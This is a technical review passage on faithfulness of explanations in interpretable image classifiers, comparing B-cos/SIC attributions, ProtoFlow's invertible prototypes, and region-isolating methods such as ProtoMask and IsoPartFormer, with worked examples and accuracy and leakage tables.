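An attribution is exact if the credits add up to the image's score. A score depends locally on a region if changing pixels outside that region doesn't change the score. A network can give exact attributions even when its scores don't depend locally on a region, because it calculates W(x) from the whole image.

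In neuron P, for example, the weight for the second pixel is zero, so the two pixels contribute 1.8 and 0 to the output of 1.8. If the second pixel changes from 4 to 0, the length of the input falls from 5 to 3 and the cosine rises from 0.6 to 1. The output rises by two thirds, to 3, even though the second pixel's contribution is 0 both before and after the change. The six-number encoding does not prevent this, because a mid-grey pixel has a shorter vector than a black one.

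SIC's similarity behaves the same way because ‖f‖ · cos²(f, v) equals (f · v̂)² / ‖f‖, where v̂ is v rescaled to length 1. Suppose f · v̂ is 30 and f has length 50, which gives a similarity of 18. If another object in the photograph only adds features of length 30 at right angles to both f and v, the length of f rises to 58.3 and the similarity drops to 15.4. The explanation assigns the new object no contribution to this similarity, positive or negative, although the object lowered it by 14%.

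This matters for the claim that SIC's maps are faithful, by which Wolf and colleagues again mean that they satisfy all six attribution axioms. Their proof of Completeness is sound for bias-free convolutional backbones, since it only restates that the contributions add up. Their proofs of the other axioms treat W(x) as fixed, on the grounds that it is constant while one image is being explained. But Sensitivity concerns what happens when a pixel changes, and W(x) then changes too. Their proof of Sensitivity concludes that if changing one pixel changes the output, that pixel must have nonzero credit before or after the change, but neuron P is a counterexample.

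The proof of Implementation Invariance has a similar gap. It assumes that if two networks always give the same output, their matrices must be equal. That is true for fixed matrices but not for ones that vary with the input. For example, the product x₁ · x₂ can be written as a weight of x₂ on the input x₁, which gives x₁ all the credit, or as a weight of x₁ on the input x₂, which gives x₂ all the credit.

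Even for a single network, the score can be divided exactly in more than one way. Multiplying each pixel of neuron P's input by its gradient gives credits of 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8. This division shows that the second pixel lowered the output, while the B-cos division gives that pixel zero credit. Completeness is therefore no reason to prefer either division.

Vision transformers also have this gap, but for a different reason. They add a position vector to each patch, and Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that some of the output then comes from these vectors rather than from the pixels. SIC's transformer version presumably has the same problem, in which case its pixel contributions do not add up exactly to the output.

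### Tests of the maps

Böhle and colleagues used the *grid pointing game* to test whether credit falls on the right part of an image. They joined nine photographs of different classes into a 3 × 3 grid and measured the share of each class's positive credit that fell on its own photograph. Spreading credit evenly would score 11%. The B-cos version of ResNet-50 scored 90.2%. Integrated gradients scored 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on an ordinary ResNet-50.

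These maps are much better at separating objects. But the game measures where the maps place credit, and neuron P shows that uncredited pixels can matter. Böhle and colleagues don't report a direct test of local dependence, which would replace the other eight photographs and record how much the score changes.

The maps did expose cases of distant evidence. Some of the networks drew positive contributions for every class from the edges of the image and used the object to subtract from the wrong classes. The maps were correct but hard to interpret. Changing the training targets to reduce the benefit of negative evidence moved the positive contributions back to the objects.

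Wolf and colleagues tested SIC on FunnyBirds, which contains synthetic pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each bird has five separate parts (beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail), so researchers can remove or replace a part without leaving a hole in the picture. All four networks in the table are from their comparison. BagNet classifies an image from small patches, as Proto-BagNet's backbone does, and "B-cos" is a B-cos network without support vectors.

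| Network | Accuracy | Background independence | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| BagNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| B-cos | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| SIC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Completeness here combines several checks of whether the map includes all the parts that matter to the classification, and is distinct from the axiom of the same name. Contrastivity measures whether the map changes appropriately when the class in question changes.

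Correctness is the most relevant column because it compares the credit for each part with the drop in the score when that part is removed. SIC scores 0.72, three times ProtoPNet's result and a large improvement over upsampling. But if exact credits predicted the effects of removal, SIC would score close to 1. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the result is lower because the test adds up the credit within each part without adjusting for the part's size. The test also used the opacity of the picture as the credit, so it did not measure the exact contributions. Some of the shortfall may still arise because a part's contribution to the score can differ from the drop in the score when that part is removed.

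BagNet's result is slightly better, at 0.76, and its small patches also guarantee locality. SIC's advantage over BagNet is mainly its accuracy on real photographs.

For chest X-rays, Wolf and colleagues compared the maps with boxes that medical staff had drawn around opaque areas of the lungs. They describe high overlap but show only examples and report no measurement of it across the whole test set. Some of the support maps covered most of the X-ray, and Wolf and colleagues concede that these are hard to interpret.

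### What SIC costs

The table gives accuracy in per cent, and balanced accuracy for the X-rays.

| Images and backbone | Ordinary network | B-cos | SIC | ProtoPNet | BagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs, ResNet50 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 74.7 | 62.3 |
| Pascal VOC, ResNet50 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 97.0 | 89.3 | 94.6 |
| RSNA X-rays, DenseNet121 | 79.8 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 77.7 |

On dogs, SIC is 3.7 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. B-cos layers account for 1.6 points of the drop and the support vectors for the other 2.1. Accuracy falls only slightly on X-rays and not at all on Pascal VOC. Pascal VOC is a weak test, though, if accuracy counts each of the 20 labels separately. Most photographs contain only one or two kinds of object, so a network that always predicted "absent" would be right more than nine times out of ten.

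SIC's lead over prototype networks on dogs depends on how well those networks were trained. ProtoPNet reached 49.2% with its own published training settings and 74.7% with a successor's. The modified ProtoPNet in *Keep the Faith* had a balanced accuracy of 80.4% with the same type of backbone. On cropped birds, Wolf and colleagues report 79.8% for SIC, within the range that Chen and colleagues reported for ProtoPNet.

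A B-cos backbone reduces accuracy more in some architectures than in others. On ImageNet, Böhle and colleagues measured a drop of 0.2 points for ResNet-50, 2.0 for ResNeXt-50 and 5.0 for ConvNeXt-Tiny. They note that researchers had tuned the training procedure specifically for ConvNeXt. Ordinary pretrained weights don't fit a B-cos network, so each backbone needs retraining.

Once that is done, explanations take little work, because a single pass through the network determines the matrix and each class has only three support maps to inspect. SIC takes longer to train than a plain B-cos network because it has to process and cluster the training set after every epoch. Wolf and colleagues consider this a potential limitation for datasets with many classes.

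### Decoding a prototype

SIC can show which pixels of a training photograph produced a support vector, but it cannot turn an arbitrary vector into an image. ProtoFlow, from *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, 2024), can do this because its backbone is a *normalizing flow*, a network in which every step has an exact inverse.

One common way to build an invertible step is to leave some numbers unchanged and use them to shift the others. With two pixels, for example, let z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂ + x₁². The image (3, 4) becomes the latent point (3, 13), and subtracting 3² from 13 recovers the 4. The rule that computes the shift does not need an inverse, so it can be a large neural network.

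A ProtoFlow prototype is not a single point but a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over latent points, and each class normally has ten. The class's density is a weighted sum of its prototypes' densities. To classify an image, the network finds its latent point z and compares the densities of the classes there:

p(c | x) = p(z | c) / Σ p(z | k), summed over all classes k

ProtoFlow shows a prototype by running the network backwards from the centre of the distribution or from points sampled around it. This generates an image from the prototype itself, so no training photograph is needed to represent it.

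Decoding a point exactly may still give a poor picture of the prototype. ProtoFlow's training normally includes a term that rewards consistent predictions for two altered versions of an image. With this term, the centres of the prototypes decoded into recognisable images, but random samples decoded into noise unless they were restricted to a small area around the centre. Without it, the centres were blurry and the samples looked good. Carmichael and colleagues conclude that a single decoded point can mislead. The prototypes of an earlier invertible model also looked like noise, so its author showed the nearest training images instead.

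Many prototypes were also redundant. Carmichael and colleagues removed 89.9% of the prototypes from the network trained on CIFAR-100, leaving about one per class on average, and accuracy fell by only 0.17 points.

### Whole images instead of parts

Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, ProtoFlow's stand for whole images. Each one decodes to a complete picture, such as a bird in its surroundings, and ProtoFlow compares it with the whole test image. ProtoFlow therefore doesn't locate the match within the image, and a user who sees a test photograph beside a decoded prototype can't tell whether the match came from the wings, the colour or the sky.

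Invertibility does not help with this, because it does not limit how pixels mix. In the two-pixel example, z₂ depends on both pixels even though both can be recovered exactly. Carmichael and colleagues say that ProtoFlow's receptive field is the full image, as ProtoPNet's is, and that attributing a prototype to a subset of pixels would be inappropriate.

They nevertheless offer a heat map of parts, which they describe as approximate and added afterwards.

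1. Average all the training images into one blurred picture.
2. Paste a 4 × 4 pixel patch of the test image into it, at the patch's original position.
3. Give the patch the density of the resulting picture under the prototype.
4. Repeat for the other patches, and highlight the top 5% of pixels.

On a 32 × 32 pixel image, patches that don't overlap would form an 8 × 8 grid, hardly finer than ProtoPNet's 7 × 7. The method does at least test each patch's effect on the network, which upsampling a heat map does not. But it tests each patch alone on a blurred background, so it misses any effect that depends on two patches together.

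In a relevance ordering test on CIFAR-10, this map did much better than a random ranking, but Carmichael and colleagues did not compare it with other heat maps. They also found that an image of pure noise has a high density under the prototypes, and that this density falls as real pixels are added in random order. So an image can have a high density without resembling the prototype, and a test that starts from noise is hard to interpret.

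### What invertibility costs

ProtoFlow is competitive only on small images. The table compares its percentage accuracy with the figures Carmichael and colleagues list for ProtoPNet and a leading ordinary classifier.

| Images | ProtoFlow's resolution | ProtoFlow | ProtoPNet | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 91.5 | 84.9 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 69.8 | – | 96.1 |
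| Flowers-102 | 64 × 64 | 59.8 | – | 99.8 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 64 × 64 | 53.6 | – | 99.2 |
| CUB-200-2011, cropped | 64 × 64 | 50.6 | 76.4 | – |

ProtoFlow performs comparably to existing prototype networks on CIFAR-10, but it trails ProtoPNet by 26 points on birds, despite the paper's abstract claiming comparable performance. Image resolution may explain much of this gap. ProtoPNet used 224 × 224 images, which have about twelve times as many pixels as ProtoFlow's 64 × 64 images, and fine differences between species can disappear at the lower resolution. The published results don't include a ProtoPNet trained on images that small, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from invertibility itself. The ordinary classifiers for flowers and pets also used larger images than ProtoFlow.

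The 64 × 64 limit comes from the available pretrained flows. ProtoFlow is also slow to classify because its backbone adds random noise to the latent point, and it averages over 100 samples per image to cancel that noise. It also averages over five altered copies of each image, so one prediction could take 500 passes, although accuracy levels off at around 25 samples.

Invertible networks may work on larger images, but the evidence is poor. Reported ImageNet accuracies for IB-INN, an earlier invertible classifier, ranged from 67% to 76%, depending on how much weight training gave to classification rather than image generation. Carmichael and colleagues tried to reproduce seven of these results and came close only once, with 74.4% against a reported 76.3%. That version gives all the weight to classification, and they say it can no longer generate images, so it could not be used to decode prototypes.

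## Separating image regions before the network compares them: ProtoMask and isolated part graphs

In SIC and ProtoFlow, any pixel can still influence any score. The most direct way to prevent this is to cut the image into regions first and give the network only the region to which the explanation will attribute the score. PixPNet does something similar with small receptive fields, but these don't depend on what the photograph shows. ProtoMask and IsoPartFormer instead use regions that follow the outlines of objects and their parts.

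### ProtoMask's crops

Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, in *ProtoMask*, modify ProtoPNet as follows.

1. A segmentation model, which is a network that outlines regions in photographs, proposes a set of masks. One mask might cover a bird's head, another the whole bird and a third some grass.
2. The smallest rectangle around each mask becomes a crop, enlarged to the size of a full input image.
3. A ResNet50 backbone turns each crop into a single vector without seeing the others.
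4. Each prototype's score is its highest similarity to any of the crops. The similarity formula and the final layer are essentially ProtoPNet's.

Projection replaces each prototype with the vector of one training crop, so "this looks like that" now compares one crop with another. There is no 7 × 7 grid to upsample into a heat map.

Meinert and colleagues tried two segmentation models. SAM2's masks can be nested, so a bird's head can have its own mask inside the mask of the whole bird. SLIT draws contour lines, and its masks never overlap. The researchers ranked each image's masks by size and kept the ranks whose average area exceeded 1% of the image. For birds, this left 11 masks per image with SAM2 and 8 with SLIT. Classifying one bird therefore takes 11 or 8 passes through the backbone, plus the segmentation.

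The crop is a rectangle, so it also contains whatever surrounds the masked region inside that rectangle. A crop of an outstretched wing may include part of the breast and a branch, and the prototype can respond to either. Cropping therefore isolates the whole rectangle rather than just the outlined part.

### Accuracy with and without cropping

The table gives accuracy in per cent. ProtoMask starts from the full photograph. For the other networks, the first number is for full photographs and the second is for photographs cropped to the object using the dataset's bounding boxes.

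| Network | Birds | Dogs | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMask, SAM2 | 73.0 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| ProtoMask, SLIT | 60.1 | 67.7 | 64.7 |
| ProtoPNet | 63.5 / 68.6 | 72.1 / 75.2 | 73.4 / 81.9 |
| ProtoPool | 67.2 / 67.7 | 72.1 / 76.8 | 77.1 / 81.3 |
| PIP-Net | 71.8 / 74.4 | 73.7 / 78.0 | 82.2 / 86.2 |

On full photographs, ProtoMask with SAM2 beats ProtoPNet by 7 to 10 percentage points on all three datasets, and the only method that beats it is PIP-Net, on cars. Some of this lead probably comes from magnification. ProtoPNet gains 3 to 9 points when it receives cropped photographs, and ProtoMask crops photographs automatically, since one of its masks will often cover the whole object. Compared with ProtoPNet on cropped photographs, ProtoMask is about 4 points ahead on birds and dogs and 1 point behind on cars.

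The older networks also perform worse in this comparison than in other papers. Meinert and colleagues trained all of them with one routine, which they say they expected to reduce accuracy. They gave PIP-Net a 7 × 7 grid, although its designers used 28 × 28. ProtoPNet reached 68.6% on cropped birds, well below the 76.4% that Sacha and colleagues obtained with a smaller ResNet.

Replacing SAM2 with SLIT as the segmentation model lowers accuracy by 12 to 16 points, which is more than most differences between the prototype networks.

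### Prototypes that show the same region

The next table covers birds, with full photographs for every network. All the measures come from PRP maps of the five most active prototypes in each image.

| Network | Location contrast | Share of bird highlighted (%) | Share of highlight on background (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMask, SAM2 | 21.6 | 42.6 | 29.6 | 6.1 |
| ProtoMask, SLIT | 16.9 | 42.6 | 29.5 | 6.0 |
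| ProtoPNet | 53.0 | 21.6 | 55.7 | 63.9 |
| ProtoPool | 50.6 | 21.8 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| PIP-Net | 83.5 | 9.9 | 77.2 | 45.6 |

The paper calls location contrast VLC, the measure of box overlap that Schlinge and colleagues took from the misalignment benchmark. A low value is good in that benchmark, but Meinert and colleagues compare different prototypes on the same image, so a high value is good. Their figures therefore measure variety among prototypes, not spatial misalignment.

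A contrast of 21.6 means that the boxes of two prototypes typically share about 78% of their combined area, so a user who asks for five reasons gets nearly the same region five times. Meinert and colleagues attribute this overlap to the masks. In their check on a small subset of the birds, masks with the same meaning recurred within a class only 9% of the time with SAM2 and 7% with SLIT. A beak prototype is of little use if the next photograph has no beak mask. A mask of the whole bird may appear more reliably, so training would favour it.

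This explanation fits the low consistency, which measures how regularly a prototype lands on the same annotated part of the bird. But the researchers did not test it with better masks, such as crops around the part positions that CUB-200-2011 provides. Training may also be a cause, since the average distance between prototypes of the same class was 0.00 despite a loss term meant to push them apart. However, ProtoPNet also had a distance of 0.00 and showed much more contrast.

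The share of the bird highlighted is harder to interpret. Meinert and colleagues count ProtoMask's 42.6% as the best result because the highlight covers the object. Schlinge and colleagues, who include the same two lead researchers, count a lower share as better because it indicates a focus on parts, which would make ProtoMask the worst in the table. Its prototypes seem to represent large portions of birds more than individual parts. The lower share on background is an advantage because less grass and sky can enter the match.

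### Why ProtoMask still needs PRP

The network reduces each crop to a single vector, which doesn't preserve where in the crop the match lies. Showing the whole crop would be safe, since it contains every pixel that the vector depends on once the masks are fixed. But the crop may contain most of a bird, so Meinert and colleagues narrow down the location with PRP, which traces the similarity score back to pixels.

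ProtoMask argues that a saliency method can do less harm inside a crop because its errors cannot leave the crop. If the crop shows a bird's head, for example, even a poor PRP map would keep the user looking at the head. The benefit shrinks as the crop grows. When the crop holds the entire bird, PRP can highlight the wing instead of the beak as easily as it could without cropping.

### How transformers mix regions

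Separating regions matters even more in a vision transformer, because attention mixes the tokens of all the patches from the first block. Each block adds to every token a weighted sum of the contents of all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax, so none is exactly zero, and after one block the token at the beak already contains a little of every patch. If each block replaced 5% of a token's content with material from other patches, 54% of the original content would remain after 12 blocks and 13% after 40, ignoring anything that flows back. Trained networks will have other proportions, but the architecture does not force the beak's token to describe only the beak.

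In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured this mixing within objects. They averaged the tokens of one part, such as a bird's head, and trained a simple classifier to predict attributes of every part from that average. They then calculated how much better a part's own features predicted its attributes than other parts' features did, on a scale where perfect prediction scores 1. With DINOv3, a widely used pretrained transformer, the advantage on birds was only 0.019. Blocking attention between parts raised it to 0.070 on birds, and from 0.036 to 0.266 on photographs of faces.

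A bird's wing therefore predicted the features of its head almost as well as the head did. This is partly because head and wing colours often go together in real birds, so the advantage stays small even without mixing. Aniraj and colleagues describe the increase on birds as about threefold. Across the seven transformers they tested both ways, it ranged from 1.2-fold to 3.7-fold on birds and from 4-fold to 15-fold on faces.

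### IsoPartFormer's parts and pairs

In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams call an explanation *region-faithful* if the network computes the evidence for each region from that region alone. They built IsoPartFormer to meet this definition. It represents an image as a graph whose nodes are parts and whose edges connect pairs of parts.

1. A preliminary stage finds the object, crops the photograph to it and assigns each of the object's patches to one of six parts. Nobody labels the parts in advance.
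2. The transformer processes each part's patches with no other patches present. It shifts their positions so that the part sits at the centre of the grid. The average of the resulting tokens is the part's descriptor, f_k.
3. For each of the 15 pairs, the last four of the transformer's 40 blocks process the tokens of both parts together. Their average is the pair's descriptor, f_uv.
4. The network compares these descriptors with a learned prototype for each part and pair of each class, and adds up the results.

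If P_ck is the prototype of class c for part k, and Q_c,uv is its prototype for the pair u and v, the score of the class is

z_c = Σ_k s · w_k · [cos(f_k, P_ck) − 1] + Σ_uv (s′/E) · [cos(f_uv, Q_c,uv) − 1]

Here s and s′ are learned scales, E is the number of pairs, and w_k is the share of the object's patches that belong to part k. If the scales are positive, a perfect match contributes 0 and a worse match contributes a negative number, so the network predicts the class with the smallest total penalty. The explanation compares each term for the predicted class with its average over the next three classes.

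Suppose s is 20 and a bird has only two parts, with no pair term. The head covers 25% of the bird and the body 75%. Species A has a cosine of 0.9 for the head and 0.8 for the body, while species B has 0.5 and 0.82.

| Part | Term for A | Term for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | −0.5 | −2.5 | 2.0 |
| Body | −3.0 | −2.7 | −0.3 |
| Total | −3.5 | −5.2 | 1.7 |

The network chooses A because of the head, although the body slightly favours B.

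The pair terms make the explanation harder to interpret. Each part belongs to five pairs. A pair's descriptor includes information about each part alone as well as the two together, so a strong term for "head and wing" could come almost entirely from the head.

The prototypes are also learned vectors. Tomczyk and colleagues show each part beside similar parts of training photographs, but they do not describe a projection step like ProtoPNet's, which would make those photographs the basis of comparison.

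### Testing for leakage

Tomczyk and colleagues also tested existing networks by isolating the regions that the networks' explanations identify as important. They ran this test first with the trained weights unchanged, then after retraining the last blocks and the classifier in isolation.

A further test replaces pixels with the image's mean colour. Let e_n(x) be the evidence for region n in image x. Let x_n be the image with every region except n replaced, and x_−n the image with only n replaced. Summing over the regions,

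cross-part conflation = Σ |e_n(x_n) − e_n(x)| / Σ |e_n(x)|

retained evidence = Σ |e_n(x_−n)| / Σ |e_n(x)|

A region-faithful network has a conflation of zero. Retained evidence should be low, because the network should no longer detect a head once a flat colour has replaced it. The table gives results on birds. PDiscoFormer classifies images from parts that it discovers during training, ProtoPFormer matches prototypes to transformer tokens, and SOP already processes groups of patches separately.

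| Network | Accuracy, full attention (%) | Accuracy, isolated (%) | Accuracy, retrained (%) | Conflation (%) | Retained evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with a transformer | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 49.0 | 83.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 33.9 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 82.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 42.8 | 66.0 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 1.7 | 11.6 |
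| IsoPartFormer, full attention | 92.6 | – | – | 20.4 | 86.0 |
| IsoPartFormer | – | – | 91.9 | 0.0 | 5.9 |

The accuracies in the "isolated" column exaggerate the dependence on other regions, because the networks were trained on whole images and not on isolated parts. PDiscoFormer lost 33 points in isolation but regained 29 with retraining, so most of its loss came from the unfamiliar input. Region size also affects accuracy. ProtoViT, whose prototypes cover only a few neighbouring patches, fell almost to chance, but it reached 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues gave it IsoPartFormer's larger parts. The retrained accuracies are better evidence of dependence on other regions, and those of ProtoPNet and ProtoPFormer are still 29 and 41 points below their original results.

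A similarity score can stay high for a plain patch even without leakage, so measurements of retained evidence need a control. IsoPartFormer provides one because its full-attention and isolated versions compute their scores in the same way. The full-attention version retains 86.0% of the evidence, and the isolated version retains 5.9%.

Isolation lowers IsoPartFormer's score by only 0.7 points on birds, 3.1 on aircraft and 1.7 on cars. These figures are for its largest transformer, which is much bigger than those in the other networks. With a transformer the same size as PDiscoFormer's, IsoPartFormer scores 90.7% on birds, still ahead of the retrained PDiscoFormer and SOP.

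Its explanations also predict the effect of removing a part. Tomczyk and colleagues ranked parts by their claimed contribution and by the actual effect of removing them, and found a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.34 for the best of the other networks. When they replaced a part with the same part from another class, that part's term indicated the new class in 57% to 80% of cases and the old class in at most 0.5% on the datasets of closely related classes.

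A pilot study with 33 people found a smaller benefit. Participants picked the correct bird from four candidates 43.4% of the time with IsoPartFormer's explanations, compared with 40.4% for a standard saliency method and 25.3% for PDiscoFormer. Tomczyk and colleagues report a significant difference only between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer.

### What the first stage can pass on

Both methods isolate regions only after an earlier stage has divided up the image, and that stage uses the whole image. In ProtoMask, a change to the background could lead SAM2 to draw a different mask, which would change the crop and its vector. Meinert and colleagues do not test how often this happens. IsoPartFormer finds its parts from transformer features of the object in context, so a change to the tail could move the boundary of the head.

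The weight w_k in the scoring formula also depends on the size of the whole object, although Tomczyk and colleagues write that every term depends only on the patches it credits. If a head has 60 of a bird's 600 patches, its weight is 0.10. If leaves then hide 200 patches of the body, the weight rises to 0.15, and the head's penalty grows by half although the head looks the same. The initial crop has a similar effect, because hiding a long tail shrinks the box around the bird and enlarges the head within it.

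A conflation of exactly zero therefore suggests that Tomczyk and colleagues kept the original parts and weights when they replaced pixels. In their swap test, the terms of the untouched parts changed by up to 0.044, perhaps because the new part was a different size. A stricter test would rerun the first stage on every altered image.

The first stage could even reveal the answer through the regions it selects. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) gives an example from text classification. A selector passes on the first word of a text if the prediction is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The classifier then only has to count the words, so the words themselves don't explain the prediction. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that popular methods allow this when they train the selector and the classifier together.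 In an image, the outline of a selected part could reveal the answer in the same way.

ProtoMask is unlikely to have this problem, because SAM2 does not learn from the classifier. IsoPartFormer trains its part finder with a separate objective, but that objective also involves classifying images, so the outlines might come to differ between species. The retained evidence suggests that the outlines carry little information by themselves. If the parts stayed fixed in that test, a part replaced by a flat colour kept its outline but lost about 94% of its evidence. An outline could still matter together with the pixels inside it. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) describes Jethani and colleagues' remedy, which adds noise to the selection during training so that the classifier cannot rely on its exact form. The same could be done with part outlines.

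### Wrong regions and lost context

If the first stage labels a twig as a leg, the network may calculate the twig's contribution exactly, but the user will read it as evidence about the leg. Isolating the regions doesn't correct this kind of error. In Aniraj and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays, the most predictive part overlapped the area that radiologists had marked in 58% of cases without isolation and 56% with it. The figure rose to 76% only when training could also adjust the regions in response to the isolated stage. That gain is uncertain, because any overlap counted as a success and the adjusted regions tended to be larger.

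Visible regions make some errors easier to correct. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) trained a network called iFAM, whose second stage sees only the patches that the first selects. In their photographs of cats and dogs, the cats were mostly indoors, and one of the network's eight parts had learned to mark indoor surroundings. Removing that part raised accuracy on the hardest group from 78.8% to 81.7%. The second stage cannot recover what the user removes, whereas when Gautam and colleagues deleted prototypes that had learned a yellow square, the remaining prototypes still carried information about it.

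Removing the surroundings can also remove useful evidence. On ordinary bird photographs, iFAM with eight parts was 90.4% accurate, compared with 91.6% for a transformer given the whole image. On birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds, iFAM was 86.2% accurate and the other transformer 68.4%. The 1.2-point loss on ordinary photographs is small, so removing context is worthwhile when backgrounds may be misleading.

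The loss can be larger for everyday objects. On crops from Pascal VOC, IsoPartFormer reached 93.6%, while the best network with full attention reached 96.8%. Tomczyk and colleagues attribute part of such gaps to the missing background, which may help identify a ship or an aircraft. But the full-attention network still scored 95.5% after retraining in isolation, so most of the gap on Pascal VOC must have another cause.
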